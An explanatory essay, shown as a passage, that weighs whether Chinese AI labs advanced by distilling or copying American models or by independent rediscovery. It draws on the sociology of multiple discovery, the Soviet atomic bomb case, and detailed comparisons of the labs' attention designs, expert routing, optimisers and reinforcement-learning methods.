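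CNAS describes an experiment that would settle how much distillation contributes, in which a Chinese lab's base model is trained twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Analysts have neither the model nor the data, and at frontier scale the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is no substitute. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which we would expect if coding and science skills are easier to distil, but also if the labs had focused their limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

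A successful cut-off would be the closest thing to a real test. If Xu and Beren are right, the affected labs would slow down briefly and then return to their old pace. A lag that kept growing would support Anthropic's view, if chip controls had not tightened at the same time. Anthropic wants the government to do both together, which would make the result much harder to interpret.

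## Simultaneous discovery as evidence about where inventions come from

The labs' parallel rise resembles simultaneous discovery, in which two or more people discover or invent the same thing at about the same time, apparently without contact. Sociologists of science have studied this pattern for a century. If it is common, several labs could have risen together without any of them stealing anything.

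### The theory of multiple discovery

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Bell and Gray each claimed the telephone in 1876. Ogburn concluded that what people invent depends heavily on the knowledge and tools they already have. Once there were boats and steam engines, someone was very likely to combine them. However much people wanted an aeroplane, nobody could build a working one until there was a light and powerful engine.

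The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases "multiples". He thought a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers turn to the problem. They may be drawn to it by developments inside the science or by needs outside it. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a commentary on Merton's work, gives his example of seventeenth-century England, where an expanding capitalist economy helped determine which problems researchers studied. Merton also noted that the theory was itself a multiple, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein had all proposed versions of it.

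Merton had collected 261 cases of multiple discovery by 1961, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, and he came to see them as the normal pattern. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that, for Merton, discoveries with only one discoverer were the ones that needed explaining. Merton thought most of them would have been multiples if others working toward the same result hadn't stopped when they saw it in print. Scientists' anxiety about being first supports this, because they would have no reason to hurry if nobody else could get there. Merton still left room for genius, since in his view a great scientist does alone what would otherwise take many lesser ones.

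### What chance alone would produce

Multiples can also arise without any discovery being inevitable. Suppose *n* teams look for something, each with a small and independent probability *p* of finding it. The expected number of successes is then μ = *np*, and the probability that exactly *k* teams succeed is close to the Poisson formula:

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

With 12 teams and a 10% chance each, μ is 1.2. The formula gives a 30% probability that nobody succeeds, 36% that one team does and 34% that two or more do. So a multiple is about as likely as a single discovery, even though each team will probably fail.

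The same value of μ roughly reproduces much of Ogburn and Thomas's list. The table compares the number of claimants for each discovery, with partners counted as one claimant, with what the formula predicts for 148 multiples.

| Independent discoverers | Cases in the list | Poisson prediction, μ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89 | 95 |
| 3 | 35 | 38 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 13 | 3 |

The formula works well for up to four discoverers and badly beyond that. The entries with the most claimants are the telescope, with nine, and the thermometer, with eight. Ogburn and Thomas marked both as disputed.

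*Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's publications, reports more thorough tests. The Poisson formula predicted almost all the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. In 1979 Simonton compared three explanations (chance, genius and the spirit of the time) using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance was the best explanation, followed by the spirit of the time. Simonton also estimated that more than a third of possible discoveries had never been made, which implies that μ is below 1.1. If that estimate is right, it is too strong to call most discoveries inevitable.

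However, a good fit doesn't show how the discoveries came about. Twelve teams with a 10% chance each give the same μ as 120 teams with a 1% chance, so we can't tell from the curve whether a few teams worked on an easier problem or many worked on a harder one. Merton admitted that we usually don't know how many others worked on a problem without solving it. Simonton later ran six computer simulations, some of which let researchers hear of one another's successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of multiples, but they differed in how many potential discoveries nobody made. We can't use the lists of multiples to detect copying either, because their compilers tried to leave out cases that weren't independent.

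### How common rediscovery is

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of simultaneous discoveries show only that they are possible. To find out how common they are, we need to look at a whole field, including the discoveries that only one team made. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 American academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the academics were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects would be beaten by the time they were finished. In structural biology, where a central database records nearly every solved protein, two or more teams had worked independently on the same or a closely related protein in 2.9% of cases.

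These rates are low, but important problems attract many more people. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins drew nearly 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the chance that someone else makes a given discovery is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will make it within 20 years. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody will make it falls to 12%. Finding a better way to train language models is as obviously valuable as solving any other research problem today, so we should expect a high rate of rediscovery in that field.

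Wars show what happens when researchers are cut off from one another. During the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the other side fell by 85% from their pre-war level, and the subjects of the two sides' papers became less similar each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. Soviet mathematicians had already done a great deal of work on such problems. Isolated communities still make some of the same discoveries, but they also begin to study different questions. When two labs repeatedly reach similar results in the same month, they are probably reading much of the same material.

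### What "in the air" means

When two teams make the same advance without contact, people usually infer that it didn't depend on the special gifts of either. They think the best explanation is that the idea was "in the air", meaning that both teams had the same prerequisites, which made it available to any competent team.

Shared prerequisites would be a common cause that explains the Chinese labs' parallel rise without theft, but this would not explain where the prerequisites came from. A lab can be capable of taking the next step even when most of the earlier steps appeared in American papers.

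The inference also fails if the two discoveries weren't really the same. Ogburn and Thomas credit both Kant and Laplace with the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, but acknowledge that Laplace's version was far more scientific. They also list Archimedes and Simon Stevin together for the principle of hydrostatics, though more than 1,800 years separate them. An article in INSEAD Knowledge similarly notes that modern papers sharing credit for a discovery vary in how alike they are. Matches are easy to find when descriptions are broad, since "both labs used reinforcement learning" is true of nearly any two AI labs in the world.

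Other cases were not independent discoveries. Galileo is one of the nine claimants to the telescope, but he built his in 1609 after hearing that someone in the Netherlands had made an instrument that made distant objects look closer. He worked out the lenses himself, but he already knew that such an instrument was possible and roughly what it did.

News of this kind can greatly increase the number of successes. Suppose four teams are trying something that nobody has done, each with a 5% chance, so μ is 0.2. The probability that two or more succeed is under 2%. If one famous team then succeeds, and the news brings in five times as many teams and makes each five times as likely to succeed, μ rises to 5 and the probability of at least two more successes is about 96%. These numbers are illustrative, but the effect is large because the news raises both the number of attempts and the chance that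 each succeeds.

However, news that something can be done doesn't give anyone the ability to do it. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile. John Landy broke four minutes 46 days after Roger Bannister did in 1954, but he had been within about two seconds of it since 1952. Those who quickly match a breakthrough were probably already close to it.

A single leak that reached several teams, as in the earlier worked example, would also look like independent discovery to anyone who didn't know about it.

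### January 2025: two reasoning models on one day

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and that results kept improving with more training and more thinking time. It didn't publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, and both companies published technical reports. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5%.

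The two labs' training methods were very similar. Both mainly rewarded the model for reaching a correct final answer. Neither method included scoring each step of the reasoning or searching through a tree of possible next steps, two more elaborate techniques that many outsiders had expected o1 to use. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both and couldn't make them work well enough. But the labs used different learning algorithms, and Moonshot's model could also read images. DeepSeek checked mathematical answers with fixed rules, while Moonshot trained a second model to check them.

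Neither lab could have copied the other's report, since the two came out on the same day. Both labs had also shown earlier reasoning models. Moonshot announced k0-math on 16 November 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November. Alibaba released a preview of its reasoning model, QwQ, on 28 November. Three Chinese labs thus presented reasoning models within two weeks of one another, nine to eleven weeks after o1-preview. We would expect this timing if the labs already had most of what they needed and o1 prompted them to start.

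Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, wrote soon after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI had little reason to flatter a competitor, so this is good evidence that DeepSeek's method was its own. But DeepSeek did have some help from o1. It knew that the approach worked and that reinforcement learning was central to it, so it had more to start from than Galileo did with the telescope.

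The shared release date probably means little. The Chinese New Year holiday began a week later, and companies like to publish before it. Rivalry also brings release dates closer together. Merton described how the rewards for being first lead scientists to publish prematurely, and a lab that expects a competitor's announcement has the same incentive. The four months after o1-preview are more informative than the shared date.

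### February 2025: two ways to read long texts

The second coincidence came within a month, when DeepSeek submitted its paper on Native Sparse Attention to a preprint server on 16 February 2025 and Moonshot submitted one on Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA) two days later. Both methods reduce the computation needed to process long texts. A standard model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Both labs instead divided the text into blocks and had the model select the few most relevant blocks for each token.

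DeepSeek and Moonshot built this idea into different designs. DeepSeek combined the selected blocks with a compressed summary of the earlier text and the most recent text in full, and trained a model this way from the start. Moonshot's method, MoBA, is simpler, and developers can add it to an existing model. Moonshot said MoBA was already handling long requests from Kimi users. If so, MoBA can't have come from DeepSeek's paper, which had been out for only two days.

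The idea built on published work. Both papers discuss Quest, an academic method from 2024 that selects relevant blocks in models that have already finished training. The obvious next step was to use the selection during training too. Both labs had also just built reasoning models, which write very long answers, so they had a pressing need to reduce the computation that long texts require. The February coincidence therefore follows partly from the January one, and we shouldn't count them as separate surprises.

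Luck also explains some simultaneous discoveries. Suppose two labs will each publish on a topic within the same 180 days. The chance that their papers appear within two days of each other is just under 3%. But five labs form ten pairs, and if every lab publishes on ten such topics, there are 100 chances for a match, so we would expect about three by luck alone. People remember these matches more readily than the many pairs of papers that came out further apart.

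The researchers could have talked to one another privately, and publication dates don't show when either team first had the idea. Still, public sources and a shared need are enough to explain both cases.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The first Soviet atomic bomb is an example of copying by a capable team. The Soviet Union tested it on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Another Los Alamos physicist, Theodore Hall, had separately passed on information about it, so Soviet officials could compare the two accounts. The Soviet leadership decided to copy the American design because they knew it worked.

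The programme also benefited from information that required no spying. Hiroshima had proved that a bomb was possible, and in August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made one. Earlier, in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a weapon.

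The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from spying. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had concluded in 1951 that espionage saved at least 18 months. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of an American design. Soviet physicists tested their own design, which was lighter and nearly twice as powerful, in September 1951, 25 months after the copy. That gap is only a rough measure of the time spying saved, because the physicists might have finished their own design sooner if they hadn't had to build the copy first, or later if they hadn't learned from it.

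One of the most successful thefts of technical secrets in history probably saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme a year or two out of most of a decade. Much of the remaining time went on work that no document could replace. The Soviet Union had to find uranium, build a reactor (which began running only in June 1948) and extract enough plutonium. A comparable saving would matter far more in AI, where Chinese labs are usually less than a year behind the frontier.

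### Telling copying from rediscovery

Scholars who compare old manuscripts have long treated shared mistakes as evidence of copying. Two scribes who both spell a word correctly may never have seen each other's work, but two who make the same odd mistake probably copied from a common source. Similarly, two labs may share a good solution because it is the best one available, but a shared error or arbitrary choice is much harder to explain without copying.

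| Feature | Suggests copying | Suggests rediscovery | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary details | The same choices where many would do, or the same errors | Different answers to the same small problems | A careful copier can change the details |
| Timing | Work begins only after the lab gets access to the source | Dated work from before that | Companies rarely publish such records |
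| Failed attempts | Few experiments before the right answer | A record of dead ends | Copiers also fail when their information is incomplete |
| Later work | Progress stalls when access ends | The lab goes on to improve the method | People can learn a great deal by copying |

The Soviet case shows that some of these signs are unreliable. Soviet physicists ran real experiments, checked the stolen information and soon produced a better design, so they look like independent inventors on the last two rows of the table. Evidence of how they got the original design settled the question. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and Russian participants and archives later confirmed that the first bomb was a copy. A skilled team can both copy and invent, and its skill makes the copying harder to detect from outside.

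Judged by the same signs, the two AI cases look like rediscovery after a public hint. The labs solved many of the smaller problems differently, DeepSeek described its failures, and both labs kept improving their methods. But this is evidence about the labs' ideas, and the papers contain much less information about their training data. Two labs that devised their own algorithms could still have trained on outputs from the same American model.

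## What each lab changed in design and training

Each coincidence of early 2025 involved a single idea, but the whole models described in the labs' technical reports differ much more. The reports also record experiments, failures and changes of mind. A lab that simply copied a finished design would have had less reason to run experiments of its own.

All five labs build transformers, a type of network that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers let each token draw on earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. Much of the labs' design work reduces the computation or memory that one of these kinds of layer needs.

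### DeepSeek's latent attention

In an attention layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values:

output = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(q · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ

Here *d* is the length of a key. The model does this in many parallel "heads", each of which can pick out something different. While generating text, the model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token.

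DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each. In ordinary attention, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token, so each layer would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens would take up about 512 gigabytes across all 61 layers, more than six of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips can hold.

DeepSeek instead stores a compressed summary from which the model can rebuild the keys and values. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the steps. The layer receives 7,168 numbers, *h*, for each token, and three learned matrices do the rest:

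c = W_down h (512 numbers, which the model stores)

k = W_key c and v = W_value c (for all 128 heads)

Training adjusts the three matrices together, so the network learns which information to keep in the summary. Because q · (W_key c) equals (W_keyᵀ q) · c, the model can transform the query once and compare it directly with each stored summary, without rebuilding the keys.

DeepSeek's models mark a token's position by rotating its key. This would prevent the shortcut, so DeepSeek puts the position into a separate key of 64 numbers that all heads share. The total is 576 numbers per token in each layer, 57 times fewer than 32,768. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the same ratio. The 128,000-token text now needs about 9 gigabytes.

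The ratio of 57 overstates DeepSeek's advantage, since most of its rivals had already replaced ordinary attention with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with two models that use grouped-query attention. DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, while Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B stores 328 and Meta's Llama-3.1 405B stores 516. Part of the difference is due to DeepSeek-V3 having fewer layers. Per layer, the other two models each store about 3.6 times as much.

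### Linear attention at MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot

A compressed cache still grows with the text. Linear attention replaces it with a memory of fixed size. Without the softmax, the attention formula needs only a running sum, which the model can keep in a matrix *S*:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ, output = Sₜ qₜ

Reading from *S* takes the same amount of computation after a million tokens as after a thousand. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, each head's *S* is a 128 × 128 matrix, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The matrix holds 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary attention head of the same width would store for 64 tokens.

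But everything the model has read must share this small space, so the model can lose exact details. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a very small network that had to retrieve exact items. The network's error rate fell from 99.4% with a fixed memory alone to zero with one full attention layer added. MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot built hybrids, in which most layers use linear attention and a few use full attention.

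MiniMax did this first at large scale. Its MiniMax-01 model of January 2025 had 456 billion parameters and 80 layers, with one full attention layer after every seven linear ones. In the linear layers, each *S* depends on the one before, so a simple program would process tokens one by one and leave most of the chip idle. MiniMax used "lightning attention", which divides the text into blocks, compares the tokens within a block directly, and uses *S* only to carry information from earlier blocks. MiniMax calculated that M1, its reasoning model with the same design, needed about a quarter as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 to write 100,000 tokens.

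Alibaba used a different memory rule in Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia had published this rule, Gated DeltaNet, the previous December. The model first looks up what its memory returns for the new key and then writes only the correction:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − αₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

The factor α fades the old contents and β sets the strength of the correction. If the faded memory already returns the right value, the bracket is zero and the model writes nothing. Alibaba used three of these layers for every full attention layer, and added a learned gate that can reduce the output of the full attention layers. Alibaba said the model, which has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, matched its older 32-billion-parameter model for under a tenth of the training cost. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*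 (2026), Alibaba kept the three-to-one pattern in Qwen3.5, whose 397-billion-parameter version has 15 full attention layers out of 60.

Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), replaces the single fading factor with a separate one for each dimension of the key. The memory can then drop some kinds of information quickly and hold on to others. In the notation above, the formula in *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) becomes

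Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Dₜ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ Dₜ kₜ) kₜᵀ

where *D* is a diagonal matrix that holds the separate factors. If they are all equal, this is exactly Gated DeltaNet. Moonshot's contribution is therefore a refinement of a published American method, together with the software that makes it fast. In its report on *Kimi Linear*, a test model with 20 KDA layers and 7 latent attention layers, Moonshot said that such a hybrid had outperformed full attention in fair comparisons for the first time.

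Kimi K3 uses the same design with 2.8 trillion parameters. Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use latent attention. The configuration in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* puts latent attention at every fourth layer and at the last one. Only these 24 layers have a cache that grows with the length of the context, so memory use rises about a quarter as fast as it would if all 93 did.

In K3.1 Pro, Moonshot kept the 69 KDA layers and replaced the other 24 with DeepSeek's sparse attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. A small "indexer" network selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, and the main attention calculation covers only those, or about 0.2% of the positions in a million-token text. Alibaba built its own indexer for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and that indexer works in much the same way, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language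 Models* (2026).

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax, the first of these labs to commit to linear attention, dropped it in October 2025. Its M2 model, which has 230 billion parameters with 10 billion active, uses full attention in every layer.

MiniMax's main reason was quality. The hybrid matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but larger versions were clearly worse at reasoning that requires connecting several facts. MiniMax could find this weakness only by running harder tests on bigger models, which took far more compute.

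The savings were also smaller in practice than in theory. Engineers have spent years optimising software for full attention, and linear attention worked poorly with several common optimisations. Its memory needs higher numerical precision, for example, and it complicates prefix caching, which reuses earlier work when many requests begin with the same text. For M2, MiniMax had also tried sliding-window attention, in which some layers attend only to the most recent tokens, but performance fell on long texts.

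Moonshot published *Kimi Linear* in the same week and came to the opposite conclusion, but the two results don't strictly contradict each other because the designs differed. MiniMax's linear layers only added to the memory and faded it, whereas Moonshot's also correct it. MiniMax also used seven linear layers for each full-attention layer, and Moonshot found that this ratio did worse on unseen text than three to one.

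Moonshot AI also ran into the caching problem, but it built a workaround rather than retreating as the other company did. In its K3 announcement, Moonshot acknowledged that KDA creates new difficulties for prefix caching, and it wrote a solution for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models.

### Smaller experts and how to keep them busy

DeepSeek also redesigned the feed-forward layers. In a mixture of experts, a router picks the highest-scoring sub-networks, or experts, for each token. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divided each expert into several smaller ones and picked proportionally more of them for each token. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while choosing 8 out of 64 quarter-sized experts allows 4.4 billion for the same computation. The paper also set aside "shared" experts that process every token, so that the others don't all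 have to learn the same basic knowledge. Its 16-billion-parameter model performed about as well as DeepSeek's ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with about 40% of the computation. The paper credits an earlier version of shared experts to Rajbhandari and others at Microsoft (2022).

A router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts, because an expert that receives more tokens gets more training, which makes the router choose it more often. The chips that hold the other experts then sit idle. Developers usually penalise this imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text.

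For DeepSeek-V3, the company added an adjustable bias bᵢ to each expert's score sᵢ. The router chooses the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After each training step, a rule lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underloaded ones by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts the router chooses, and their weight in the output still depends on sᵢ.

DeepSeek tested the bias method on a model with 229 billion parameters. Compared with the usual penalty, it raised the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 74.5% and on a programming test from 40.2% to 46.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 68.3% to 67.2%.

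DeepSeek then found that an ordinary penalty could match its own bias method. On a model with a billion parameters, the penalty reached the same prediction error as the bias method (2.253) when DeepSeek calculated it over a whole batch of texts, and a slightly higher error (2.258) when DeepSeek calculated it for each text separately. The advantage apparently came from letting individual texts use the experts unevenly, which both the bias method and the batch-wide penalty allow.

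The other labs arranged their experts differently. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 128 small experts and no shared one (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*). Moonshot used 384 experts in Kimi K2 and 896 in K3, of which 16 process each token. It also replaced fixed adjustments like DeepSeek's with a rule that calculates the right allocation from the spread of the router's scores. K3 compresses each token before the experts process it. Raschka describes this as essentially the method used in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, more than twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro (genaiassembling, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*).

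### Moonshot's repair to the Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. DeepSeek-V3 used AdamW, the standard choice, which sets the step size for each weight separately. Moonshot used Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan introduced in 2024. Muon treats a matrix of weights as a whole. It keeps a running average *M* of the recent gradients (the directions that would reduce the error), which one can write as

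M = U Σ Vᵀ

where Σ lists how strong the average is in each of several independent directions. Muon then changes the weights by roughly U Vᵀ, so every direction gets an equally large step, including weak ones that AdamW would mostly neglect. In experiments from early 2025, Moonshot reached the same prediction error with Muon as with AdamW using about half the computation.

Muon became unstable at larger scale. The scores q · k / √d inside some attention heads kept growing, and in a medium-sized training run they passed 1,000. At that size, a head puts nearly all its weight on a single token and training can break down.

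Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, finds the highest score *m* in each head after every update. It multiplies both the query and key matrices of any head whose *m* is above 100 by √(100/*m*), and leaves the other heads unchanged. For example, if *m* is 400, QK-Clip halves both matrices, which lowers the score to 400 × ½ × ½ = 100.

Latent attention needed a special case because all heads share the key that encodes position, and shrinking it for one head would affect the others. Moonshot applies the whole reduction to the matching part of that head's query instead. This problem arises only when a lab combines Muon with DeepSeek's design. DeepSeek-V3 used AdamW, so Moonshot could hardly have taken the solution from it.

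According to a Chinese commentary citing the appendix of *Kimi K2*, 12.7% of attention heads went over the limit and needed the repair at least once in the first 70,000 training steps, and none did after that. Moonshot finished pretraining the model without any sudden jumps in error.

### Reinforcement learning: one method and several repairs

DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, PPO, needs a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer should be expected to score. GRPO dispenses with it. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the average score *r* of the group serves as the yardstick:

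Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer's advantage *A* is then +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

To save time, labs generate a large batch of answers and update the model several times before generating more. The model that learns is then no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

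w = (token's probability in the current model) / (its probability in the model that wrote it)

GRPO multiplies the advantage by *w*. When an update has already pushed *w* too far in the rewarded direction, for instance above 1.27 in a correct answer, GRPO excludes the token from the gradient.

Alibaba found that this correction could ruin the training of large models. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of the experts the router chose for the same answer changed after each update of a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model. The ratios then fluctuated sharply, and training could collapse irreversibly. Alibaba's earlier workaround was to record which experts had handled each token and force the model to use them again. This worked, but it required extra memory and communication between chips.

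Their new method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

s = (answer's probability in the current model / its probability in the model that wrote it)^(1/number of tokens)

In GSPO, *s* is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose the three tokens of a correct answer have ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2. GRPO gives the first token half weight and ignores the last. Under GSPO, *s* is 1 and all three tokens count equally. GSPO dropped about a hundred times as many tokens from training as GRPO did, because it discards whole answers, but it still improved the model more with the same amount of computation.

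GSPO's success is better established than the reason for it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a later test that kept the rule for discarding answers but removed the weighting by *s*. The learning curves with and without the weighting mostly overlapped, so the weighting that Zheng and colleagues emphasise is probably not essential.

MiniMax had published a different repair a month earlier, with M1. It noticed that GRPO was discarding words like "however" and "wait", at which a model stops to check its own reasoning. Such words are rare at first. If the probability of one rises from 1% to 2%, its ratio is 2 and GRPO ignores it, although this is just the behaviour that the training should encourage. MiniMax's method, CISPO, limits the ratio but keeps the token:

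update ∝ Σₜ min(wₜ, limit) × A × ∇ log π(tokenₜ)

Here ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes the token more likely. MiniMax reported that CISPO reached the same score on competition mathematics in half as many steps as DAPO, ByteDance's improved version of GRPO. M1's whole reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 chips, which cost about $535,000 to rent.

Zheng and colleagues cite MiniMax on the instability, so Alibaba's team knew of that work and still chose another solution. Moonshot didn't use GRPO's formula for Kimi K2 either. It also compared each answer with the group's average, but it trained the model to minimise a squared error:

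(rᵢ − mean of r − τ log(πₙₑw / πₒₗd))²

In this formula, πₙₑw and πₒₗd are the answer's probabilities under the current and earlier models. The constant τ penalizes large changes between them, which serves the same purpose as clipping in GRPO.

### Zhipu's training for agent tasks

Zhipu's most distinctive work is on training models to act as agents that search the web or repair software over many steps. During training, some attempts at a task finish in a minute and others take much longer, so a system that waits for a whole batch leaves chips idle. Zhipu's open-source framework, slime, lets one group of chips generate attempts while another trains the model on the finished ones. For mathematics and similar tasks, where idle time is less of a problem, slime can run both jobs on the same chips.

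Zhipu's August 2025 report on GLM-4.5 describes how the company used the framework. Zhipu first trained separate specialists in reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, then trained one model on the outputs of all three. This is distillation, but from Zhipu's own models. In agent tasks, the reward depended on the final result, such as whether repaired software passed its tests. If the model wrote a tool command in the wrong format, the attempt ended immediately with a score of zero. Zhipu also alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on the improved model's answers, so that each round started from better examples.

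Other teams had commonly started with short answers and gradually raised the permitted length. Zhipu found that the short stages made the model lose some of its ability to reason at length, which it never fully regained, so Zhipu allowed 64,000 tokens from the start.

Moonshot later built something similar on a larger scale. It trained nine specialist models for K3 and merged them into one, according to notes on Moonshot AI's report. The agent training used 51 million isolated virtual machines, according to codepointer.

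### The designs compared

The table compares representative models from each lab. A dash means that the lab didn't name its optimiser when it released the model.

| Model | Attention | Optimiser | Reinforcement learning | Parameters: total / active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | AdamW | GRPO | 671 billion / 37 billion |
| Qwen3-Next | 3 Gated DeltaNet layers to 1 full | – | GSPO | 80 billion / 3 billion |
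| Kimi K2 | Latent | Muon with QK-Clip | Squared error against the group average | 1 trillion / 32 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA layers, 24 latent | Per-Head Muon | Nine specialists, then merged | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion |
| GLM-4.5 | Grouped-query | Muon | GRPO variant, with slime | 355 billion / 32 billion |
| MiniMax-M1 | 7 lightning layers to 1 full | AdamW | CISPO | 456 billion / 46 billion |
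| MiniMax-M2 | Full | – | CISPO | 230 billion / 10 billion |

The labs differ even in small settings, such as the number of attention heads. Moonshot gave Kimi K2 64 heads, half as many as DeepSeek-V3. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), it did so because doubling the heads would have lowered the prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2% but raised the computation for a 128,000-token text by 83%. Zhipu instead gave GLM-4.5 about two and a half times as many heads as usual for its width. It found that the extra heads didn't lower the prediction error but did improve scores on reasoning tests.

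### What the differences are evidence of

These differences are strong evidence against the version of the theft explanation in which all the labs worked from the same stolen blueprint. Labs with a common blueprint would have no obvious reason to use four different reinforcement learning formulas, change the number of attention heads in opposite directions, or disagree about linear attention. The features they share are mostly public, since several labs start from designs that DeepSeek has published.

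Labs get these experimental results by training their own models and observing how they fail, and the results are also hard to get from another lab's model. Moonshot can't learn from Claude's answers how many of Kimi K2's attention heads will exceed a limit, nor can Alibaba learn from them how many experts will change after an update.

The clearest case is MiniMax, which built two large models around linear attention, found a weakness that the usual tests had missed, and abandoned the approach even though it had been the company's most distinctive feature. A lab with access to a rival's proven recipe could have skipped this trial and error.

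We know about the experiments only from the labs' own accounts, which may leave out anything embarrassing. But outsiders can check a good deal. Anyone can confirm from K3's published configuration that it has 69 linear layers, and other researchers have rerun GSPO and corrected the explanation for it. A lab would need a lot of expertise to invent a history of failures that held up to these checks.

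The companies' accounts suggest the same thing. The Epoch AI study *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published before they went public. It compares the estimated cost of each company's final training runs with the company's total spending on computing for research and development.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
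|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

That leaves about $109 million at MiniMax and $189 million at Z.ai for everything else, including experiments, generating synthetic data and training unreleased models. If the labs could copy what worked, they should need fewer experiments, and final runs should take up a larger share of their spending than at OpenAI. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's is higher, as the copying explanation predicts, but about 40% of its training cost went on a video-generation model. Without that model, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

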